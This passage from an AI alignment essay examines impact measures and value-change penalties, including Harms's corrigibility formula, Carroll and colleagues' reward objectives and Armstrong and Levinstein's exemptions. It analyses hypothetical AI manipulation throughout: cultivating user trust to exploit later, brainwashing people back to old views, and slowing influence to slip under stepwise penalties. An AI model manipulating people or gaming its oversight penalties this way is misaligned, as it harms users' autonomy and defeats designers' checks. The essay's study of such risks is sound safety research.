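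One reply is that people's goals are not like this. After losing at Go, people can still switch the program off and do everything else they did before, whereas real catastrophes destroy their ability to achieve many different goals. A measure of that ability might detect catastrophes even if the designer doesn't know which goals people have. The reply is fairly convincing for a disaster that destroys a city, but less so for the reserve, since the person keeps their money and their options for a long time and merely stops using their own judgement. A designer who relies on the reply is also already making at least a weak assumption about what people value.

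A second reply is that critics should describe a catastrophe with little measured impact before concluding that a neutral measure must fail. Nobody has yet designed a good measure, but that does not prove that one is impossible. Shah says that he has not proved his claim, and he treats it as a challenge that any proposed measure should meet.

A gradual loss of control is one candidate for such a catastrophe. As the world becomes more complicated, people might rely on AI systems for more and more decisions until they could no longer choose where events were heading. Yet people also want AI systems to help them negotiate agreements and improve their institutions, which would also change the world a great deal. It is hard to say how the bad outcome has more impact than the good one. The reserve is the same problem on the scale of one person. This example does not establish Shah's general claim,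 because a better measure might still separate the two outcomes. The equal-charge argument doesn't need that claim, since it applies only when the measured changes are the same.

A third reply is to give up neutrality. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Victoria Krakovna, who led the work on stepwise baselines, said she largely agreed with Shah that an impact measure could not be both value-agnostic and useful. She mentioned an example of Armstrong's in which a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool, though she was not sure how much she liked it. The spill matters only if the water was special in some way, and telling the two cases apart requires information about people's preferences. However, she did not think neutrality was very important. Designers could build preferences into the way the measure describes the world, or into the weights it gives to different options.

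If designers have to learn what people value anyway, it is unclear why they would still need an impact measure. Krakovna was uncertain whether developing one would be any easier than learning human values in general, but she suggested that a separate term for low impact might make the system's objective easier to interpret. In the case of teaching, designers could inspect and debate the weights given to understanding and to dependence.

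*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) observes that limiting an AI system's capabilities can reduce the risk from a badly specified objective but also limits the value the system can produce. It calls reducing the risk without losing that value an important open problem, and suggests that a system might keep learning people's preferences while it operates. This approach would no longer be value-neutral, but it could avoid penalizing teaching if the system learned that people welcome being taught. However, a person who has come to depend on a system may welcome its advice just as much, so the system would need evidence about people's preferences that its own influence had not shaped.

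## What do designs that restrict all change in people's values end up forbidding?

A system that learns what people want might also change their wants to ones that are easier to satisfy. Designers could try to prevent this by restricting every change in people's values relative to the baseline, without sorting good changes from bad. This seems to allow much ordinary teaching, since someone can learn how compound interest works without changing what they value.

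### Harms's similarity factor

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a design of this kind in 2024. His aim is corrigibility, which roughly means that an AI system helps the people in charge of it correct it, redirect it or switch it off. He thinks this should be the system's only goal, because any other goal could give it a reason to resist correction. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) restates the idea for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current chatbots. Such a model's overriding objective would be to empower designated people to guide, correct and control it.

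Harms tried to express corrigibility as a formula:

$$\text{corrigibility}(\pi) = \text{empowerment}(\pi) \times \text{sim}\big(P(V \mid \pi),\, P(V \mid \pi_0)\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, and $\pi_0$ is the null policy of doing nothing. Empowerment is how much more power the person has under $\pi$ than under $\pi_0$, where power is roughly the degree to which the person's own choices steer the world towards what they value. $V$ stands for the person's values, and $P(V \mid \pi)$ is the probability of each possible set of values if the system follows $\pi$. The last factor, sim, measures how similar the two sets of probabilities are, from 0 if they do not overlap to 1 if they are identical. Harms gives the example $\text{sim} = e^{-D}$, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution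 is from another.

The formula needs the second factor because a system that only maximized empowerment would completely reshape what people want if that increased their power. Harms multiplied the factors instead of subtracting a penalty because he did not know how many units of empowerment a given change in values should be worth.

This appears to remove the problem of choosing $\mu$, but the weight is still there. When empowerment is positive, taking logarithms of Harms's formula gives

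$$\ln(\text{corrigibility}) = \ln(\text{empowerment}) - D.$$

Value change carries a penalty with a weight of 1. If designers chose $e^{-2D}$ instead of $e^{-D}$, the measure would still run from 0 to 1, but the weight would double.

### The cost of a philosophy lesson

Suppose a system helps someone with letters and errands, which is worth 10 units of empowerment (all numbers here are invented). Without the system, this person has a 90% chance of putting their family first and a 10% chance of caring about strangers just as much. The errands do not affect these chances, so sim is 1 and the system scores 10.

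The system could also teach the person some philosophy. The lesson would help them work out and express what they want, raising empowerment to 12, but it would also change the chances to 60% and 40%. Then

$$D = 0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.9} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.1} \approx 0.31,$$

so sim is about 0.73 and the score is about 8.8. The system does better by running the errands and staying silent about philosophy. Total empowerment would have to reach about 13.7 before the lesson was worth giving.

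Complete inactivity would be worse than either option, because it is the null policy against which the person's gain in power is measured, and so it scores zero. If the errands were worth only 2 units, the lesson would score higher, by about 2.9 to 2. The fall in sim cuts the score for everything the system achieves by the same 27%, so the penalty for the lesson is larger when the system is more useful in other ways.

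Harms concedes most of this. He calls his comparison "perhaps overly simple" and says it discourages the system from helping people change in ways they would endorse on reflection, even by talking about the history of philosophy. He kept it because he knew of nothing better and thought it would do for toy problems.

His separate formula for manipulation has the same fault. He wanted it to combine a loss of power with a change in values, and wrote

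$$\text{manipulation}(\pi) = \frac{1 + \max(0, -\text{empowerment}(\pi))}{\text{sim}} - 1.$$

The philosophy lesson scores about 0.37 on this measure, although it makes the person more powerful. Any change in the probabilities of their values gives a positive score. Harms pointed out that almost every action has a tiny chance of changing someone's values, so a fixed penalty for any manipulation would apply to nearly everything a system did.

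The factor can also be too lenient, because it compares the probabilities the system assigns to a person's values, not the values themselves. Suppose the system thinks someone is equally likely to put family first or to care about strangers just as much, and a lesson would switch them from whichever view they hold to the other. The probabilities are still 50% each after the lesson, so sim is 1, even though the person has changed their mind.

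### Unlearning and outside influence

A more serious concession is that the system might brainwash people into unlearning value changes it had caused. Suppose it mentions a philosopher while helping with a letter, and the chances shift to 60% and 40% as before. The errands are now worth only about 7.3. If the system can persuade the person to return to their old outlook, the score goes back to 10, so doing this is worthwhile for the system as long as it reduces empowerment by less than about 2.7 units. The agent that put the vase back on the conveyor belt had the same kind of incentive, but here the system would be undoing a person's considered view.

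A reader of Harms's proposal objected that the system also couldn't defend people against manipulation by others, perhaps even if they asked it to. For example, a cult might have an 80% chance of converting someone if the system does nothing, but only a 5% chance if the system warns them. The warning protects the person's current values, but it makes their future values very different from those in the baseline. Under Harms's example similarity measure, sim falls to about 0.26, so the system loses almost three quarters of its score unless the warning empowers the person enough to compensate.

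Harms agreed and thought the problem was worse, because the system couldn't even let people protect themselves with general tools it had made. In the extreme, it might manipulate people on behalf of whoever would have influenced them if it weren't there.

Over long periods, it is also unclear what the baseline contains. If a system did nothing for years, its owners would presumably switch it off and build another. If the replacement would have changed their values, the original has an incentive to produce the same change. Harms suggests that comparing values only over the current time step would avoid some of this problem.

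One commenter proposed that the system do what the person wants, including about their own future values. Harms answered with an example. On Monday, he wants his Tuesday self to want to exercise, but he doesn't trust an AI to rearrange his mind. A system that acted on its own reading of his wishes might manipulate him into wanting exercise. Harms thinks it should follow his instructions instead, even if his mistrust is unjustified. The commenter replied that a good system would notice the conflict and ask him when and how he wanted to be influenced.

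Another reader thought a highly capable system would probably have to tell legitimate changes of mind from manipulation. Mistakes in either direction would be dangerous. If the system mistook a legitimate change of mind for manipulation, it might stop accepting correction from that person. If it mistook some kind of manipulation for a legitimate change of mind, it could use that manipulation to steer the person towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. Harms agreed that this was the least clear part of his plan.

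### What Harms withdrew

In a follow-up essay the next year, Harms withdrew the formula because its measure of power contained a subtraction that could reward a system for making the universe as bad as possible by most people's standards. The similarity factor was not his reason. He recommends keeping the formula only as a cautionary tale, but still believes corrigibility is the best single goal to aim for.

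In the same essay, he is less optimistic than he was about reaching that goal by trial and error. He had hoped that developers could start with a nearly corrigible system and fix its flaws one at a time. He now thinks that such a system may need an entirely new design, and that the visible signs of its flaws may disappear well before the flaws do.

This also weakens his alternative to the formula. Harms had more faith in training a system on carefully chosen examples, because people can often recognize manipulation in a concrete case without being able to define it. Developers would start with a narrow set of tasks, list what manipulation would look like there, and train the system to be passive everywhere else. The reader who had raised the problem of outside manipulation worried that such examples would mix several ideas of manipulation, so whether the system generalized sensibly would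 depend on luck. In an interview with Wilbin recorded in October 2025, Harms said that essentially no empirical work on his proposal had followed, so it was still unknown whether examples could teach a system to distinguish a philosophy lesson from brainwashing.

### Which version of the person should count?

Harms's formula is meant to preserve the values someone would have had without the AI. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight answers to the question of whose evaluation a system should use when a person changes.

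Carroll and colleagues start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made in steps. At each step, the system takes an action, the world moves from one state to another, and a reward function scores the step. The usual model has one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues add a variable, $\theta$, for the person's cognitive state, which includes their preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they evaluate what the system does. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, $R_\theta$, and the system's actions can change $\theta$ as well as the outside world.

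In the main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. In his natural state, Bob would score this at −100 each time, but seeing the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores it at +100. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his natural state. The natural Bob would not want to see the theories even if he came to believe them, and the converted Bob would want to see them even if he stopped believing them.

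Suppose the system tries to maximize the sum of Bob's scores, each given by Bob as he is at the time. This is the real-time reward objective. If doing nothing scores zero, showing him theories for $H$ steps earns

$$-100 + 100(H-1).$$

The total is zero over two steps and positive over any longer period, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert Bob and keep him converted. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) come closest to this objective, because they count each click when the user makes it.

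The table shows how a system pursuing each objective would treat Bob if he starts in his natural state, and how the objective can fail in that case or in others.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What happens to Bob | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Converts him, given at least three steps | Rewards influence that pays off later |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts him, even in one step | Ignores all earlier objections |
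| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Would keep an existing conspiracy theorist converted |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have developed without the system | Leaves him alone | Can push people into lives they come to dislike |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system must not alter how they develop | Leaves him alone | Permits only inaction in most of the examples |
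| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Can favour clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One cognitive state that designers select as correct | Depends on their choice | Designers may choose badly |
| ParetoUD | Every state the person could reach | Leaves him alone | May permit only inaction |

The initial reward objective gives the system no reason to make Bob easier to please, but it can still fail when someone's present wishes require a change in that person. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has a great ambition to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system guided by his initial reward function would encourage him to become a poet and then to remain one, even though the new Derek scores every further step at −10. The natural shifts objective leads to the same mistake,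 because Derek would have kept the ambition if the system had left him alone.

Designers also cannot reliably avoid harmful influence by limiting how far ahead the system plans. During training, a system cannot carry out influence that takes longer than its planning horizon. This would exclude some slow manipulation, but also, as Carroll and colleagues point out, teaching someone a complex concept. Some harmful influence takes only one step. Clickbait, for example, raises a user's satisfaction immediately and damages their trust later, so a system that planned further ahead could have a reason to avoid it.

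### Two objectives that restrict influence

Constrained real-time reward is the closest of the eight to a ban on all influence. The system may please the person at each step only if their cognitive states develop with exactly the same probabilities as under the null policy. Harms's formula lets a system accept a lower sim in exchange for enough extra empowerment, but here no benefit is large enough to justify even a small change. A tutor under this rule could help a pupil only in ways that didn't change how the pupil would develop, which explains why Carroll and colleagues find that inaction is the only optimal policy in most of their examples.

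They designed ParetoUD to allow some good influence. UD stands for unambiguous desirability, and a policy has this property if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_0) \quad \text{for every } \theta,$$

where $EU_\theta$ is the total reward that the person in state $\theta$ would expect. No version of the person may think the policy worse than having no active system at all. Among the policies that pass, the system chooses one that cannot be improved for some version of the person without making it worse for another. Carroll and colleagues note that influence is the whole point of some systems, including educational assistants and therapy chatbots, so a rule against all influence would be a poor fit for them.

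ParetoUD could allow the lesson on compound interest. If the person values the lesson at 5 before understanding it and at 8 afterwards, both versions of them prefer it to silence. But the condition covers every cognitive state the system could bring about, even those it does not intend to. Suppose the system could persuade this person that charging interest is immoral, and they would then score the lesson at −1. The lesson fails the test because that version of the person would object, even though it will never exist. A more persuasive system can bring about more cognitive states, so the same lesson may face more objections.

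Carroll and colleagues point out that the mathematical structure of Bob's example can also describe influence that seems desirable. A teenager might score piano lessons at −100 but come to love them and score them at +100. The real-time objective favors giving the lessons and ParetoUD forbids them, just as with the conspiracy theories. This supports the equal-charge argument even when the designers know every reward function and how each action will change the person, because they would still have to decide which evaluations should have authority.

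The examples are small and artificial. They show that each objective can fail, but not how often a real tutor or adviser would face such a conflict. People welcome many lessons both before and after learning them, and ParetoUD allows these unless the person would object in some other state they could reach. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic for a similar reason. People often help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences should count, and they think AI systems might too. When no action satisfies every version of the person, they suggest asking whether anyone should build the system at all.

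### Would a purely factual lesson escape?

Harms's restriction applies only to values. In his model, beliefs affect what a person does but are separate from $V$. If a lesson on compound interest changes how someone saves but not what they want the money for, sim stays at 1. The lesson could also raise the score by helping them act on their values.

But whether a change counts as one in values or beliefs depends on how designers describe the person's values. Harms illustrates his measure of power with a queen who scores broccoli at −50, cake at +10 and pizza at +80. Suppose she learns that broccoli prevents a disease she fears, and now ranks it above cake. If her values are scores for foods, they have changed and sim falls, but if they are scores for whole outcomes, including her health, only her beliefs have changed and sim stays at 1. Teaching someone a fact reliably avoids the restriction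 only if the designers describe values in terms of what people ultimately care about.

In Carroll and colleagues' model, beliefs are part of the cognitive state, so a lesson counts as influence whenever it changes how someone evaluates the system's actions. A person might find a reminder to save annoying before learning about compound interest and welcome it afterwards. Trivia can have this effect too, since someone who has just learned the capital of Mongolia gains less from being told it again. The constrained objective would forbid both lessons unless the person would have learned the same things at the same time without the system.

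Designers could avoid this by treating factual knowledge as part of the outside world instead of the cognitive state. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who applied the model would have to decide where to draw this line. Treating all beliefs as part of the outside world would exempt false beliefs along with true ones. For example, if Bob came to believe a conspiracy theory without caring about anything new, the similarity factor in Harms's formula would not fall, because conspiracy theories are claims of fact.

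A restriction on value change could miss the reserve in the same way. Someone may stop checking a system's recommendations because they have come to believe that checking is unnecessary. They can hand over their savings in month 18 without any change in what they want, and only the empowerment factor in Harms's formula could reflect the loss. A reserve built on loyalty would be easier to detect, because a person who has become loyal to the system cares about something new.

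## Can a different baseline spare the lesson?

Harms's formula compares a person with how they would be if the system had done nothing since it started, so whatever they have learned from it keeps counting as a change. Designers could avoid this with a baseline that includes earlier lessons, or one that includes the changes people go through anyway.

### Freezing the system for one minute

When readers pointed out problems with his comparison, Harms suggested shortening it. He imagined a system connected to a truly random quantum coin that has a 1 in $10^{30}$ chance each minute of making the system do nothing for that minute. The coin will almost certainly never stop the system, but the possibility lets the system estimate what the person would value if it had just frozen. Harms expects this to be roughly what the person values now. The short pause also removes the uncertainty about what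 would happen in the system's absence, because nobody would replace a system that stopped for a minute.

In the earlier example, a philosophy lesson changed the chances of two outlooks from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40%. Suppose the system gave that lesson yesterday and is running errands today. Under the original baseline, the lesson keeps sim at 0.73, so errands worth 10 units score about 7.3. Under the one-minute baseline, the person has had the lesson whether or not the system freezes now, so sim is 1 and the errands score 10.

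The system also has no reason to make the person unlearn philosophy. If it could persuade them back to their old outlook within a minute, the divergence would be

$$D = 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.4} \approx 0.23,$$

which lowers sim to about 0.80 and the score to 8.

The shorter comparison also lets the system defend a person against outsiders. A cult that needs months to convert someone makes no progress in a minute, so a warning about the cult hardly moves the person away from the baseline. Harms's example is a fortress that the system builds at the person's request to keep manipulators out. He accepts that, over the years, the person's values may end up far from what they would have been without the system. The defence fails against someone who works fast. If a caller would win the person over within the minute, the baseline includes the conversion, so cutting off the call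 would lower the system's score. A longer step would make such cases more common.

The system still pays for a lesson while giving it, though much less if the lesson is gradual. If the whole change happened in one minute, $D$ would be 0.31, as before. If the lesson takes thirty minutes and moves the chances by one percentage point a minute, the thirty divergences add up to only about 0.009. For a small change $\delta$ in a probability $p$,

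$$D \approx \frac{\delta^2}{2p(1-p)},$$

so splitting a change into twice as many steps roughly halves the total penalty.

A one-minute comparison can also miss a change. If the system recommends a book that the person reads next week, their values are the same at the end of the minute. Naiff and Goel describe choosing a long enough window as a problem for any baseline that starts from the present. An inaction rollout would extend the comparison, but *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* points out that it assumes the agent never finishes what it started. A tutor who teaches a simplified rule today and corrects it tomorrow would be penalised as if the correction never came. The paper suggests simulating the agent's current policy instead. That could also reveal the reserve, since the simulation would include the recommendation in month 18, but designers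 would have to forecast the system's behaviour as well as the person's.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) objects to stepwise baselines because they give an agent no incentive to undo a delayed side effect once it has acted, and recommends measuring from the start instead. The objection is fair when the effect is harmful. If a system has misled someone or made them dependent, the one-minute baseline already includes the damage, so the system can leave it in place without penalty, just as it can leave a lesson in place, while a quick correction counts as a new change.

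### The natural-change baseline

People's preferences change even without an AI system, and designers could use that change as the baseline. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried this with simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. A recommender system chooses which items, such as videos, to show each user. If developers train it to maximize engagement over a long period, it has an incentive to shift users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. The researchers wanted to predict these shifts before deployment and penalize those that strayed too far from shifts they considered safe.

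Records of past use contain only the menus that users saw and the items they picked, so preferences have to be inferred:

1. A neural network reads a user's past menus and choices and estimates their preferences at the next step.
2. A choice model, which the researchers assume in advance, turns those preferences and the next menu into a probability for each item.
3. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the choices that users actually made.
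4. To test a new recommender, the researchers let it pick a menu, draw a simulated choice, add both to the history and repeat.

The choice model is necessary because different preferences can produce the same choices. The penalty also requires estimating what the user's preferences would be if they had used a different recommender from the beginning. To do this, the researchers train another network to infer the user's initial preferences from later behaviour, then simulate forward from those preferences.

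Carroll and colleagues define two safe courses for a user's preferences. One is no change, which they call very crude. The other is natural change, ideally the way preferences would develop if the user could see all the available content and had full control over the process. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so the researchers substitute a recommender that shows random content.

Suppose the list of numbers $u_t$ describes the user's preferences at step $t$, and $x_t$ describes the item they choose. Their engagement with the item is the product $x_t \cdot u_t$. The distance from a safe course is

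$$d = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t \cdot u_t - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\right].$$

This measures how much more the user likes the chosen items than they would have liked them with the safe preferences. Subtracting both distances from total engagement, with weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$, gives the recommender this score at each step:

$$(1-\nu_1-\nu_2)\, x_t \cdot u_t + \nu_1\, x_t \cdot u_0 + \nu_2\, x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{natural}}.$$

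In the experiments, all three terms had equal weight, so a high score required items that matched the user's current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had after seeing random content.

The simulated users' preferences were points on a circle, starting near 130°. Users gradually adopted preferences that suited the content they expected to see. The researchers made users' choices more predictable around 80°, and even more so around 270°, so a recommender could get more engagement there. With random content, users mostly drifted towards 80°. A recommender that planned ahead without a penalty drove them to 270°.

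| Recommender | Engagement, actual preferences | Engagement, initial preferences | Engagement, natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Looks one step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

(The published totals differ slightly from the sums because of rounding.)

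The penalty cut actual engagement by about 30%, which Carroll and colleagues describe as a slight loss. The higher total is weak evidence of success on its own, because they trained the penalized recommender to maximize it. But they also found that users' preferences stayed closer to both safe courses.

These results assume perfect knowledge of how the simulated users change. When the researchers trained the recommenders on the network's predictions instead, the true totals were 3.36 without the penalty and 15.52 with it. The network ranked the two correctly, but it estimated the unpenalized total at 7.17, more than twice the true figure. Such an overestimate would make a manipulative system look safer than it is.

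### Would natural change spare a tutor?

A lesson adds nothing to the penalty under this baseline if the person would have learned the same thing at the same time anyway. It can also add nothing if they would not have learned it, because $d$ counts only differences in how much they value the chosen items. For example, the penalty is zero if they would value a lesson on compound interest at 5 with or without the system's influence. But if the lesson gets them interested in finance, they might value each further book on the subject at 8 instead of the 2 they would naturally have given it. Each of those books the system recommends then adds 6 to the penalty.

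Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their list of safe shifts is incomplete, so the method will penalize some harmless recommenders. In a more critical 2024 paper on changing reward functions, they observe that people's natural development may itself be flawed, and that a system tied to it would not help them improve beyond it. This is a serious limitation for a tutor, whose pupils come to learn what they would not have learned alone.

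The natural-change baseline catches the reserve better than the one-minute freeze does. Suppose that in month 18 the person values the system's investment recommendation at 8, but would have valued it at −5 if they had never come to rely on the system. The distance is 13, and a system that plans that far ahead would account for the resulting penalty from the first day. The year of helpful answers could still incur almost no penalty, since the person would have liked most of them anyway.

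All of this depends on estimating what the person would have been like after eighteen months without the system. The researchers trained their models on 7,500 simulated histories, each ten steps long. Recommender companies have far more data, because every click records a choice from a known menu. Most beliefs leave no such record, such as a person's decision to stop checking their adviser's recommendations. Logs of conversations with AI systems may contain hints of this, but they don't show what the same person would have believed without the conversations.

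Designers would also struggle to collect the missing data. To learn how people respond to months of efforts to win their loyalty, a network needs examples, and researchers could produce them only by exposing people to the influence that the penalty is meant to prevent. The persuasion experiments described earlier offer a partial substitute, but most of them tested a single conversation on a narrow topic. Carroll and colleagues expect that real users, whose preferences depend on their beliefs about the world, could require much more, and more varied, data than the simulation did.

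### Slow cultivation

The one-step baseline needs less data, because designers only have to predict the effect of a short pause. But it resets at every step, which could let a system build up influence in small amounts. As an invented example, suppose designers compare the person each day with how they would have been if the system had paused for that day. One system raises the person's loyalty by 0.2 points a day for a year, or 73 points in all. Another gives a single lesson that shifts a belief by 4 points in one day.

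The result depends on how the penalty adds up the daily changes. In the last column, $g$ is again the reserve's value to the system.

| Daily penalty | Lesson | Year of cultivation | Reward a lesson needs when the penalty deters the reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the part of a change above 1 point | 3 | 0 | No weight deters the reserve |
| The change squared | 16 | 14.6 | more than about 1.1g |
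| The change itself | 4 | 73 | more than about 0.05g |

In this example, a penalty that exempts 1 point a day to allow for ordinary influence applies only to the lesson.

The squared penalty is larger for the lesson than for the entire year of cultivation, although the cultivation changes the person 18 times as much. A total change of $T$ points spread evenly over $n$ days has a penalty of $T^2/n$, so a system can always reduce the penalty by going more slowly. Building up 73 points of loyalty incurs a smaller penalty than the lesson if it takes more than 333 days. Shorter steps make this worse. If designers compared the person every hour, the penalty for a year of steady cultivation would be only about 0.6, while the penalty for a lesson that had its whole effect within an hour would still be 16. Harms's example measure behaves almost like a squared penalty when changes are small, so his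 one-minute comparison has the same weakness.

Under a linear penalty, the system gains nothing by spreading a change over many days. A weight that deters the reserve still allows a lesson with a modest reward. But the lesson incurs a penalty of 4, so eighteen such lessons in a year would incur 72, almost as much as the cultivation. The linear penalty also works only if the designers' model can detect a daily change of 0.2 points. If the model rounds each change to the nearest point, it records zero every day.

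Designers could lengthen the step instead. Harms thought that considering only the present moment might be too extreme, and wondered about spreading the comparison over a short period. Naiff and Goel discuss a similar compromise, in which the agent plans several steps at once and the baseline is inaction over the same period. With a 30-day window, the cultivation amounts to 6 points and the lesson to 4, so an allowance of 5 would spare the lesson and penalize the cultivation. However, the system could slow the cultivation to 5 points per window and still build up about 61 points of loyalty a year without penalty. If it had already given one lesson in the same window, it would also have a reason to undo part of that lesson before giving another. Naiff and Goel warn that this compromise allows offsetting within the window and misses impacts that arrive after it, although they think it may suit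 tasks in which a temporary impact should be undone.

A tutor can also reduce its penalty by going slowly. Spreading the 4-point lesson over 20 days cuts the squared penalty from 16 to 0.8, and the daily allowance removes the penalty entirely. But the one-step baselines that spare gradual teaching also let a reserve accumulate gradually. The linear version penalizes both the reserve and the lesson. A natural-change baseline spares lessons that people would have learned anyway and lessons that don't change their preferences. It could still penalize the reserve at activation, but only if designers can estimate what the person would have become without the system.

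## Can the answer, or a lesson the person asked for, be exempted?

Designers could name the effect they want and exempt it from the penalty instead of changing the baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein favour this approach because designers cannot list every harmful effect in advance but often have a fairly clear idea of the good effect they want.

### Exempting the message

The simplest exemption covers whatever the AI says. If the AI sends a sensible message $O$, the world with the AI on ($X$) immediately differs from the world with it off ($\neg X$). Armstrong and Levinstein therefore compare two worlds that contain the same message:

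$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X, O) - P(V_w \mid \neg X, O) \right|.$$

The second term makes sense only if the message could appear without the AI, so the proposal adds a backup machine that prints a random message when the AI is off. A random string of 1,000 characters from a 30-character keyboard has about a 1 in $10^{1477}$ chance of matching a given explanation of compound interest. Any chance above zero is enough, because the formula covers only the cases in which the match occurs.

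In an earlier example, a woman had a 60% chance of raising her pension contribution with the AI on and a 40% chance with it off, which made $R$ 0.2. Suppose the whole difference comes from the AI's explanation of compound interest. If the backup machine happened to print the same explanation, she would read the same words and have the same 60% chance, so $R$ falls to zero. If the AI also broke into the bank's computers and raised the chance to 90%, $R$ would be 0.3. (This assumes she cannot tell which machine wrote the explanation, which is one reason to keep the AI in a sealed box.)

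The reserve is exempt too, because the system can build it entirely through messages. If both worlds contain the year of answers and the recommendation in month 18, the person hands over their savings in both, and the penalty is zero. The stepwise penalty was better because it at least applied to the recommendation. Under the exemption, the reserve is worthwhile for the system if it brings any gain, whatever the value of $\mu$.

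Armstrong and Levinstein call this an "unsafe output channel" and say that the message can still be very dangerous. The exemption is meant to block the AI's other routes to influence, so that the message is the only remaining risk. That is useful for an AI that also controls bank accounts or factory equipment, but a chatbot that only writes text has no other routes to block. An AI would also incur no penalty for the actions of someone it persuaded to act on its behalf.

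Their example has a single message. If designers switched the AI off after one answer, it could not return in month 18 to use the person's trust. But one long answer could still mislead someone badly, and a tutor that cannot take follow-up questions would be much less useful.

### Exempting success

Armstrong and Levinstein also consider putting a stand-in inside the box to write a message when the AI is off. The stand-in could be a person, an emulation of a human brain, a simpler chatbot or a random selection of messages from the internet. A sensible message would then no longer reveal that the AI had run. But the penalty would push the AI to imitate the stand-in perfectly, so a brilliant AI tutor would give mediocre lessons if its stand-in were a mediocre chatbot.

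To get more out of the AI, they exempt a successful result instead of the message. In their example, the AI gives its owners stock-market advice. If the owners' fortune has grown tenfold after a year, they announce that the advice was good. Call this announcement $A$. The penalty compares only worlds that contain it:

$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X, A) - P(V_w \mid \neg X, A) \right|.$$

The world where the AI's advice made the owners rich must therefore resemble the world where a lucky tip made them rich. They are rich in both worlds, so their wealth adds nothing to the penalty.

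Success without the AI should not be too improbable, or the comparison world may be strange. Armstrong and Levinstein describe a version in which the designers know the exact odds. The AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and if the AI is off, a random selector picks one instead. The owners make the announcement if the chosen stock beats all the others, so $P(A \mid \neg X)$ is 1/1,000. An AI that found the winner 90% of the time would make success 900 times as likely and incur no penalty for the improvement.

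Telling the AI to bring about the announcement would be dangerous, since it might force the owners to make it. Using the announcement as a condition in the penalty is safer. In worlds without the AI, the announcement nearly always follows a real success, so a world with a forced announcement and poor owners would differ from those worlds and receive a penalty.

In a teaching version, $A$ could be the announcement that the learner passed a test on compound interest a week after the lesson. If the AI is off, a random selector gives her one of fifty ready-made explanations. Suppose that 80% of learners pass after the AI's lesson and 20% after a ready-made one, and that 60% of those who pass raise their pension contributions, compared with 40% of those who fail. (These numbers, like the others in this section, are invented.) Overall, 56% raise their contributions with the AI and 44% without it,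 which would normally make $R$ 0.12. When the comparison is limited to learners who pass, the figure is 60% either way, so $R$ is zero.

The reserve, by contrast, is not exempt. Suppose the AI teaches the same material in a way that also wins learners' trust. Of those who pass, 80% would follow its bad recommendation in month 18, compared with 30% of those who passed after a ready-made explanation, so $R$ is 0.5. Designers could set $\mu$ high enough to deter the AI from building the reserve without discouraging the lesson, which was impossible in the 24-month example when the lesson and the reserve were worth the same. The equal-charge argument does not apply here because the formula uses more than a list of changes. It also uses the designers' chosen test, which marks understanding compound interest as a change they want.

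The test still requires a forecast that reaches month 18. It also requires a stand-in that does not itself encourage reliance, or the comparison world will contain the same reliance. The formula also leaves out learners who fail, so an AI could plan to win the loyalty of exactly those people without being penalized. Designers could close this gap by adding a second comparison, between learners who fail with the AI and learners who fail without it. Neither comparison would penalize the AI for helping more people pass.

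The formula can also penalize good teaching. Suppose half the learners are keen. After a ready-made explanation, 36% of the keen learners pass and 4% of the others, so nine in ten of those who pass are keen. After the AI's lesson, 90% of the keen learners pass and 70% of the others, so only 56% of those who pass are keen. If 70% of the keen learners who pass raise their contributions and 30% of the others who pass do, the share of all passing learners who raise them is 66% without the AI and 52.5% with it. $R$ is 0.135, although the AI has only taught people who would otherwise have failed. The stock example avoids this problem because a random pick's success depends on luck and not on who owns the shares.

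Many lessons also have no test. Someone who asks whether to leave their job may get excellent advice that nobody could grade a week later. Even with a test, almost nobody would pass a very difficult subject without the AI, so the few who did would make a poor comparison group.

Armstrong and Levinstein also describe permitting a large effect by splitting the task. A single low-impact AI would refuse to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid, because deflecting it would change the world enormously. They imagine two AIs, each caring only about worlds where the other is off. One works out the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical. Each expects the laser to miss, so neither counts its own output as a large impact, but together they hit the asteroid. A lesson is harder to split. The coordinates fit together because there is only one right answer, but two AIs that couldn't see each other's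 work might write halves of different explanations. The pupil might also mention one AI to the other, and Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the behaviour of such AIs may become undefined once they notice each other.

### An ordinary amount of influence

A test would also be little help with a philosophy lesson, since two good students can reach opposite conclusions. A reader of Harms's corrigibility proposal suggested that an instruction such as "teach me about philosophy" should allow the AI an ordinary amount of influence. The AI would consider the straightforward ways of carrying out the instruction and avoid any with an unusual effect on the person's values.

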